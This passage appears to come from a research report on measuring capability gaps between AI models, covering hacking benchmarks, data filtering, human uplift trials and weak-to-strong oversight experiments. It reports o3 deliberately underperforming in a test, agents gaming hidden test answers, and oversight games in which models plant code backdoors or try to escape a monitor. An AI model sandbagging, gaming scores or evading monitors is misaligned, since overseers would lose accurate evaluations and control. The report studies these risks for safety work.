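Further training can change the gap without a new base model, as it did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.2 scored 15.6 points below Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored 14.4 points above it. The gap moved by 30 points in two months, while the Opus score stayed the same.

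Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026) attributes the improvement to longer training, more varied tasks and larger-scale reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3's score also rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, which tests long software projects.

These gains may explain why Z.ai got so much more from extra training than OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that general weaknesses at long tasks limited gpt-oss. OpenAI's training focused on hacking and did little to fix those weaknesses, whereas Z.ai's broader programme improved general tool use as well as hacking.

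A criminal group might not have been able to make the improvement Z.ai made with GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had its own training systems and specialists, and probably far more computing than such a group could afford. But once someone publishes a model's weights, a test result is only a minimum for what the model can do. The original developer, a rival company or a government may later get better results from the same weights.

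Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. A delay gives selected security partners time to work, but once the weights were released, anyone running them could do so without the controls. Testing before release therefore needs to cover what further training could add, as well as the version the developer plans to publish.

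### Removing attack material from training

A developer can also try to make a model less capable of harm from the start. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and reported that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's failure rate doubled, but it kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

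It is harder to establish whether the lost ability would stay lost, and the best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before training small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might not need to have learned it.

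The gpt-oss study found less benefit from filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on more biology might therefore bring no quick gains. They also list restoring the removed documents as an untried way to get more from the model.

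Their result can't show whether effective filtering lasts, because if the filter barely reduced the model's ability, there was little to restore. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider research that removing a whole scientific field can have a lasting effect, while removing a narrow topic often doesn't. They consider it an open question whether removing hacking knowledge would have a lasting effect, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

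Filtering will probably be less durable for hacking than for biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining 81% suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which developers want to keep. GLM-5.3 shows that practice can improve hacking quickly, and a model can check for itself whether its attacks on software work. These are reasons to expect someone could restore the lost points, but they don't show that anyone has done so with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

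Casper and colleagues argue that developers can only hope to make undoing a safeguard expensive enough to deter attackers. A filter that costs a million dollars to reverse could still stop most criminals. Judging a safeguard would require developers to report the model's score at release, its score after a serious attempt to restore the capability, and what that attempt cost.

### Equal tokens and equal money

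A budget curve plots a model's success against the tokens, time or money it has used. A single score is one point on that curve.

In Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's model grew when both had more time. The website gmagazine, repeating the company's figures, reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Anthropic's model, named Mythos 5 in gmagazine and Fable 5 in Z.ai's card, solved 181 and 247. Its lead grew from 76 tasks to 117, so a two-hour test would have understated its lead for someone willing to wait six hours.

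Comparing models at equal spending can shift the result the other way. One run of Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated network cost $85, which would buy dozens of V4 Pro runs. GLM-5.2 falls in between, at an estimated $46 a run.

Suppose one run of Opus 4.6 has a 60% chance of succeeding, and $85 buys n runs of a cheaper model. If those runs are independent, each needs a success chance of 1 − 0.4^(1/n) for the cheaper model to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

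| Model and price | Runs for $85 | Success rate needed per run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, $85 | 1 | 60% |
| GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 | 39% |
| V4 Pro, $1.19 | 71 | 1.3% |
| V4 Pro, $5.36 | 16 | 5.6% |

The last row allows for a price rise. Yicai reports that DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's peak output price from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens in August 2026. If the cost of a whole run rose by the same factor of 4.5, it would be about $5.36. Agents read more tokens than they write, so the actual increase could differ. A price change can therefore alter a cost-adjusted gap even when the models stay the same.

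AISI also compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. These figures are useful to anyone with many routine tasks, but they leave out the tasks that only the stronger model can solve, where cheaper attempts with the weaker model don't help.

Plotting a budget curve against money instead of tokens stretches or compresses it sideways without raising its highest point. GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's network after about 11 steps, so a lower price per token wouldn't by itself get it to step 32. A cheap model benefits from repeated runs only if some of them get past the point where most fail. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges, which is probably too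 many for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

Comparing two models at equal tokens is a reasonable way to measure how well they use the same amount of work, but comparing them at equal cost is better for estimating what an attacker or defender can do with a fixed budget. Advertised prices are only a starting point for the cost comparison, because AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, and someone running the weights on their own hardware would have different costs.

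### Models that underperform on purpose

All these adjustments assume that the model is trying to do well, but a model can score low on purpose. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrong after finding documents indicating that a model that did too well wouldn't be deployed. The researchers had built the scenario to test for this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that o3 held back in ordinary evaluations.

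Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to recognise from a model's answers alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities, and another tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Better prompts sometimes failed to bring out the hidden ability, but further training restored it in full, even with only one correct example of the task.

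Training also raised the scores of some models that hadn't been sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was. The distinction hardly matters for measuring a capability gap, because the higher score is closer to what the model can do either way.

Anyone with enough computing power can run this check on an open-weight model, but outside testers usually need the developer's help to retrain a closed one. If a closed model hides its ability, its measured lead will be too small, and outsiders will have few ways to detect the error.

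## Trials of how much AI helps people

Misuse usually involves a person as well as a model, and the person has to ask the right questions, notice bad answers and carry out the work. Uplift compares what people achieve with the model and with the tools they would otherwise use:

uplift(A) = result with A − result with other tools

The gap that matters for misuse is the difference between two models' uplift for the same people on the same task. The result with other tools appears in both terms, so it cancels out:

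uplift(A) − uplift(B) = result with A − result with B

Researchers can measure the gap between how much two models help people by giving model A to some people and model B to others. They need a third group, with neither model, only if they also want to know whether the models help at all.

### Score gaps and differences in uplift

Two invented cases show how much a benchmark gap can differ from a gap in uplift. In the first, a laboratory job requires correct instructions and steady hands. Model A answers 90% of the questions on a laboratory benchmark correctly and model B answers 70%. B makes more mistakes, but novices who use it still end up with workable instructions. With either model, only one novice in ten can do the manual work, so A's 20-point lead doesn't change how many succeed.

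In the second case, model A scores 83% and model B scores 80%. The three-point difference comes from questions about a single step where nearly every novice gets stuck, and only model A gets novices past it.

| Case | Benchmark scores, A and B | Success without AI | Success with B | Success with A | Difference in uplift, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill is the bottleneck | 90% and 70% | 6% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
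| One step stops most novices | 83% and 80% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 35 |

A regulator who saw only the benchmark scores would worry about the wrong pair of models.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work, held in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without their safety filters.

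Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it in gene therapy. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%).

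Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the results seem to show no uplift. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

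The intermediate results favour AI more. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

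The result may have been modest because a text conversation can't teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. A 2026 model recommended the right ones.

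If manual skill was the main barrier, a better model will add little, as in the first invented case, but if bad advice was the main barrier, a moderately better model could add a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence makes a large gain more plausible than the trial's headline result suggested, at least for the DNA task. It doesn't show that novices would succeed with the better advice.

### Novices at a computer

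AI helped much more with biology tasks that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, which used models from the same period as Active Site's. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each did longer coding and design tasks either with AI or with only the internet.

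Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

The exception was a virus-design task on which the two groups scored about the same, 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Everyone in the study had received the scientific paper describing the method, so no one had to search for it. Uplift can disappear when the alternative tools improve, even if the model stays the same.

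The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for the AI alone. Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found its questions posted online. Giving a novice a strong model therefore doesn't guarantee that the novice can use its full ability.

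### Written attack plans

Other trials ask people to plan an attack on paper and have experts grade the plans. In the largest, Amazon tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared plans from 527 participants with only basic relevant education, or none for the nuclear scenario. In each field, 35 to 49 people used the model from the start, 42 to 47 used only a search engine, and about 45 used the search engine on the first day and then improved their plans with the model on the second.

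The graders didn't know who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range and the rise was statistically significant, both for writing a new plan and for improving an old one. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and no score exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

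The chemical results show why an answer that looks dangerous is weak evidence of uplift. Experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over what people could do with a search engine.

Amazon's rule for material uplift may be stricter than a misuse decision needs. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but didn't help with existing ones would not meet it, even though an attacker needs only one kind of help. In at least one field, the two kinds of uplift changed in opposite directions. The finding of "no material uplift" in three fields therefore doesn't mean there was no uplift.

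Earlier trials were much smaller. RAND's 2024 study compared 15 teams using models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in their biological attack plans (P = 0.64). OpenAI's study from the same year also assessed only written work.

Anthropic has run several trials of how much AI helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says it uses the internet as the comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a plan in the trial for Claude Opus 4. The model-assisted group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

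By mid-2026 the tasks had become harder. For Mythos 5, Anthropic asked ten chemists with doctorates to work on new chemical agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but one unusually good or bad chemist in a group of three could change the estimate a lot. In a separate trial, five teams of three worked on biological scenarios, and none produced a plan free of critical gaps.

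Fewer trials of hacking have been published. In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), novices completed 39 phases of an attack with an AI model and 32 without, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was significant (P = 0.34 and P = 0.75), and the researchers warned that the design could have biased the comparison. The trial gives little guidance about current models because the model it used was far weaker than those that now complete simulated network attacks unaided.

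### Trials that compare two models

Most of these trials compare people who use a model with people who use no AI. Only a few give different people different models, which is the comparison needed to measure a capability gap.

An early example comes from the acquisition trials in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, the report it published with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. If both figures are relative to the same internet-only group, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the true ratio could be quite different.

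In its trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
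| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 group had one more critical failure than the group with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, or the difference may be chance. Either way, something other than the model could account for a good part of the 2.3-failure gap.

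The size of the gap also depends on which outcome is measured. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one with either model had two critical failures, so the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was zero when measured by working protocols. The average number of critical failures is still a useful warning, because a model that removes two failures at a time may soon remove the last ones.

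In June, Mythos 5 scored no higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's automated virology tests, with 56% against 57% on one and 77% against 81% on another. Yet the Deloitte panel that tried to misuse Mythos 5 judged it more capable overall. Anthropic attributes the lower score on the second test partly to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rewarded. An automated grader deducts points for a skipped step even when a person using the model could ask about it.

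### Software developers

A trial outside weapons research also found that AI's measured effect differed from what people expected. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

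The models were at the frontier in early 2025, but experienced developers on familiar projects already had a very good alternative in their own knowledge. The result shouldn't carry over to novices or to today's models. The more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI helped them. Expert testers who rate a model's help on a scale, as Anthropic's do, may make the same mistake. In Active Site's trial, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less confident that it had.

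METR, where Becker and colleagues work, later compared two models directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to try to make the same AI training program run faster, and each had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This result doesn't contradict the slowdown from 2025, because the pilot has no group without AI and so measures only the difference in uplift, not the uplift itself. It also covers a single task with a clear numerical target, which probably suits AI better than most work. Still, the design is the closest match so far to what a misuse decision needs, and a speed-up is easier to interpret than a difference in benchmark points. The same design could also be used with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

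### Old models, small groups and willing participants

Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then, the main models it tested were well behind the frontier, and by most estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models, open-weight models had reached the same general level. A slow trial of a closed model can therefore still be informative about open-weight models that anyone can download, though its results come too late to guide the closed model's release.

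Re-examining conversations from an old trial is quicker than running a new one. If a newer model corrects the advice that held novices back, that is a reason to run a new trial sooner. Re-examining old conversations can't replace the new trial, because people ask different follow-up questions when they get different answers.

Small groups produce unstable results. In June 2026, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using AI and asked them to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist outscored all three teams that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead. The newer model was modestly more capable, so specialists are unlikely to have become more important. Chance is a simpler explanation for the change, since each exercise had only five or six teams.

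The participants aren't attackers either, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. A real attacker might be more persistent than a paid student, spend more than the 156 hours in Active Site's trial and ask other people for help. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and an inventory that included the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain secretly. Amazon's participants wrote plans that nobody will carry out, so the graders had to guess whether the plans would work.

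People also contribute less and less to the results these trials measure. In the virology trial, Mythos Preview working alone had slightly fewer critical failures than biologists with doctorates who used it. On a task like that, evaluators learn little more from comparing assisted people than from comparing the models alone, which costs far less. Human trials are still necessary where the work is physical, where the user has to decide what to ask for, or where safeguards restrict the person's use of the model.

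Safeguards may not matter much to a patient user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. This suggests that, at least for mid-2025 models, a closed model provided about as much uplift with its safeguards as it would have without them, though it doesn't show that the safeguards never stopped anyone.

### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

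The case for judging releases by their marginal risk comes from Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their baseline for an open-weight model includes closed models as well as older technology, such as web search. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, their method has six steps:

1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
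2. Assess the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

This approach guards against the common mistake of treating any harmful answer from a model as proof that the model is dangerous. Amazon's chemical results, for example, showed harmful answers without material uplift. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

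The human trials so far don't quite supply the evidence needed for the fourth step. Their control groups had a search engine and no AI, whereas an attacker in 2026 already has the best open-weight model. The relevant comparison for a new open-weight release is between people using the new model and similar people using the old one. OpenAI's gpt-oss study compared new and old models but didn't test how much they helped people.

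Always using the latest alternative as the baseline can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone, and each new model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points over the previous one. A rule that blocks any release adding 5 points or more would allow every one of these models, and after ten releases 45% of novices would succeed.

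Competition makes this worse. One developer can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model, and the rival can then justify its next release in the same way. Each developer may be right about the marginal risk of its own release, because holding back a single model would have prevented little. With open-weight models, nobody can withdraw the earlier releases once their combined risk turns out to be too large.

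Measurement error adds to the problem by making small improvements hard to detect. A trial with Active Site's numbers would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. If developers treat "no significant difference" as "no marginal risk", they can overlook even fairly large improvements. According to Anthropic's September system card, the company may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That saves effort on any one model, but a series of modest improvements could add up to a large one without a new trial.

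### A fixed baseline and its cost

The obvious solution is to measure every model against the same starting point. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. In the invented example, a limit of 20 percentage points above the original 5% would block the sixth release, however little it improved on the fifth.

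By then, though, people can already use the fifth model. Blocking the sixth prevents a rise of 4 points and leaves the other 20 in place. Every later model would exceed the limit too, so the test would no longer separate releases that make a difference from those that don't. A developer that obeyed the limit would give up useful products while attackers used a rival's model, unless its rivals had to obey it too.

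A baseline from 2023 is also becoming harder to reproduce. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and Active Site had to block those answers. Four of its 76 internet-only participants still reported occasionally using AI to study. People who have spent years working with AI may also search and plan differently without it than people did in 2023.

A claim about uplift means little unless it names the baseline, because different baselines can give opposite results for the same model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses "significant uplift" to mean giving a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A model could give large uplift over the tools of 2023 but no significant uplift by that standard, if a rival offers something equally good.

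Developers should report uplift over both the fixed and the moving baseline. Uplift over the fixed baseline shows how much help attackers now have in total, which determines how strong safeguards and public defences need to be. Uplift over the moving baseline, the best current alternative, shows what one more release would change. When total uplift is high but each release adds only a small amount, stopping one developer will achieve little, so the remedy has to cover many developers at once.

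### What a misuse decision needs

A measure of the capability gap for misuse should compare how well similar people do with the new model and with the best model already available to them, on a task whose outcome matters to an attacker.

Measuring that gap by counting successes requires more people than any laboratory trial has yet recruited. If 10% of novices succeed with one model and 15% with another, a trial needs about 680 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be nearly nine times Active Site's total. Researchers can learn more from smaller groups by recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, or how long people take to reach a fixed standard, as METR did.

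The decision should also take into account the whole range of uncertainty. Active Site's pooled estimate was 1.4 times, but its interval reached 2.62. A company choosing a teaching tool can use the 1.4 estimate, but someone deciding whether to publish weights permanently should ask whether an effect of 2.6 times would be acceptable, because the trial didn't rule it out.

Few developers will run a large trial for every release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations and work with third parties. A workable compromise would be to test each model alone and check its advice on problems that stopped novices in earlier trials, then run a new human trial when either result improves sharply. Developers should compare each model with the one used in the last human trial, so that small gains over several releases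 are also caught.

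## Experiments in which a weaker model checks a stronger one

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both models on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of them and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%. A company that had Opus 4.5 check Opus 4.6's work could truthfully say that its overseer is about three months behind, or that it solves less than half as many of these puzzles. But an oversight decision depends on how often the overseer would approve a wrong answer, which neither description measures.

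Measuring the capability gap in months is especially uninformative when a weaker model checks a stronger one. The overseer is often the previous model from the same company, so its lag is just the time between two releases. If Anthropic had waited another three months to release Opus 4.6, the lag would have been three months longer, but Opus 4.5 would have been no worse at judging it.

### Judging work and doing it

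Checking work is often easier than doing it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that many methods for improving language models rely on this. It also mentions documented cases in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Checking can be harder for people too when flaws are hidden. A reviewer may need days to find a flaw that a programmer slipped into a long program in a minute.

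In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the five models that proposed answers solved 60–74% of the tasks alone and gave the right verdict on 76–91% of answers. This comparison overstates their skill at judging, because a yes-or-no verdict is easy to guess. A judge that approved every answer from a model with 74% accuracy would be right 74% of the time but catch no errors. An overseer therefore needs two scores: the share of bad work it approves and the share of good work it rejects. Approving bad work causes harm, while rejecting good work wastes time and teaches people to ignore the overseer.

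Being able to do a task seems to help a model judge answers to it. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-flash as a judge in two subjects. The model solved 73% of the GPQA science questions itself and could tell right answers to them from wrong ones. In mathematics it solved 8%, and its verdicts were close to random. The 8% counts every run that used up its token budget as a failure, so a larger budget might have improved the result.

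General ability is a less reliable guide to how well a model checks answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the strongest general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the worst at noticing that an answer had left something out, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, tied for best. The models' scores differed by only about 10 points on 50 questions, so the exact order may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the stronger model was better at this.

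A better judge may also add little if it lacks the information it needs. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that, on hard tool-use tasks, six judges without reference answers all scored between 77% and 82% on most of the agents they assessed. The drop in scores from easy to hard tasks was about 1.5 times as large without reference answers as with them.

A model's work also becomes harder to judge as the model improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 answering models and found that judges caught fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. Stronger models contradicted themselves less often and made fewer other obvious errors, so their remaining errors were subtler. A company that upgrades a model but keeps the same overseer should expect the overseer to miss a larger share of errors.

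### Weak-to-strong training

The best-known early experiment measured what a weak supervisor can teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model and a strong one as stand-ins for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The OpenAI team worked in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
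2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the team trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. This was the strong ceiling.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

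A share of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two invented cases show that a high share can go with many errors:

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Share recovered | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 60% | 84% | 90% | (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.8 | 16% |
| Easy task | 96% | 97% | 98% | (97 − 96) ÷ (98 − 96) = 0.5 | 3% |

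The student with the better ratio makes more than five times as many errors. Even a perfect ratio on the hard task would leave 10% of its answers wrong.

On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It could recover nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. On the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which replies people prefer, the stronger models recovered only about 10%.

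The size of the gap affected tasks differently. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when it was small but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. On language benchmarks, larger students recovered a larger share. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This improved the chess results but helped little with language and not at all with people's preferences.

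Later work suggests that the usual ceiling is too low. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that a weak supervisor can answer some questions that the strong model can't. In their 180 training runs, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, so the students closed a 0.46 share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the ceiling also includes the questions that only the supervisor could answer, it rises to 89.2% and the share falls to 0.33, even though the students' answers are the same.

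Anthropic researchers have since used AI agents to look for better training methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chat replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

That experiment used small models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. One of the agents' methods recovered 0.78 of the gap on these models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's much larger Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also raised their scores without improving supervision, for example by working out the hidden test answers from the scoring system's replies. Not all the gains came from such tricks,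 since two of the methods carried over to mathematics and one of those also worked on code.

The larger limitation for oversight is that these experiments study teaching. The student has no incentive to hide anything, and the experiments don't measure how many of its bad answers the supervisor would catch.

### Oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures checking more directly by having models play games against each other. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives a separate rating for each. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning the game, the same factor of ten as on CAISI's scale.

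The researchers then compared these game ratings with the models' general ratings from Arena. They expected a game rating to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise in a straight line as they improve, and level off once further improvement no longer helps. The slope of the line is the number of game points a model gains in that role for each point of general rating.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of higher general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
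|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the killer among them | Both roles improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Opponents improve much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

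Debate looks more than five times as safe as the wargame mostly because of the games' rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore barely better than guessing.

The percentages for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines. They also assumed the best possible chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one and every check has to succeed.

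The slopes also need careful interpretation. In the backdoor code game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Reviewers found the working backdoors of strong models about as easily as those of weak ones, so the game doesn't show that stronger models hide flaws better.

The method is still useful for testing any proposal for a single permitted gap, including a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. Suppose a company wants its overseer to win 90% of the time. Those are odds of nine to one, so the overseer's game rating must be at least 382 points above its opponent's (400 × log₁₀ 9). Suppose also that an overseer leads by 500 game points when the two models have equal general ability. The opponent can then gain 118 game points before the success rate falls below 90%. How much general ability that allows depends on the slope:

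| Opponent's gain in game points per general point | Largest general gap that keeps 90% success |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 590 points |
| 1 | 118 points |
| 2 | 59 points |

Even an overseer as capable as its opponent would miss the target in a game where it leads by less than 382 points. A limit of 118 points would be needlessly strict for some kinds of work and unsafe for others.

A safe gap can also become unsafe as both models improve. If opponents gain half a game point more than overseers for each general point, raising both models by 200 general points gives the opponent 100 more game points than the overseer gains. An overseer's 90% success rate would then fall to about 84%, even though the gap in general points hadn't changed.

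### Debates and critics

Researchers have tried to help weak judges by having models debate each other. Debate has helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

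| Stronger model and judge | Tasks each solves alone | Solving gap, points | Gain from debate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
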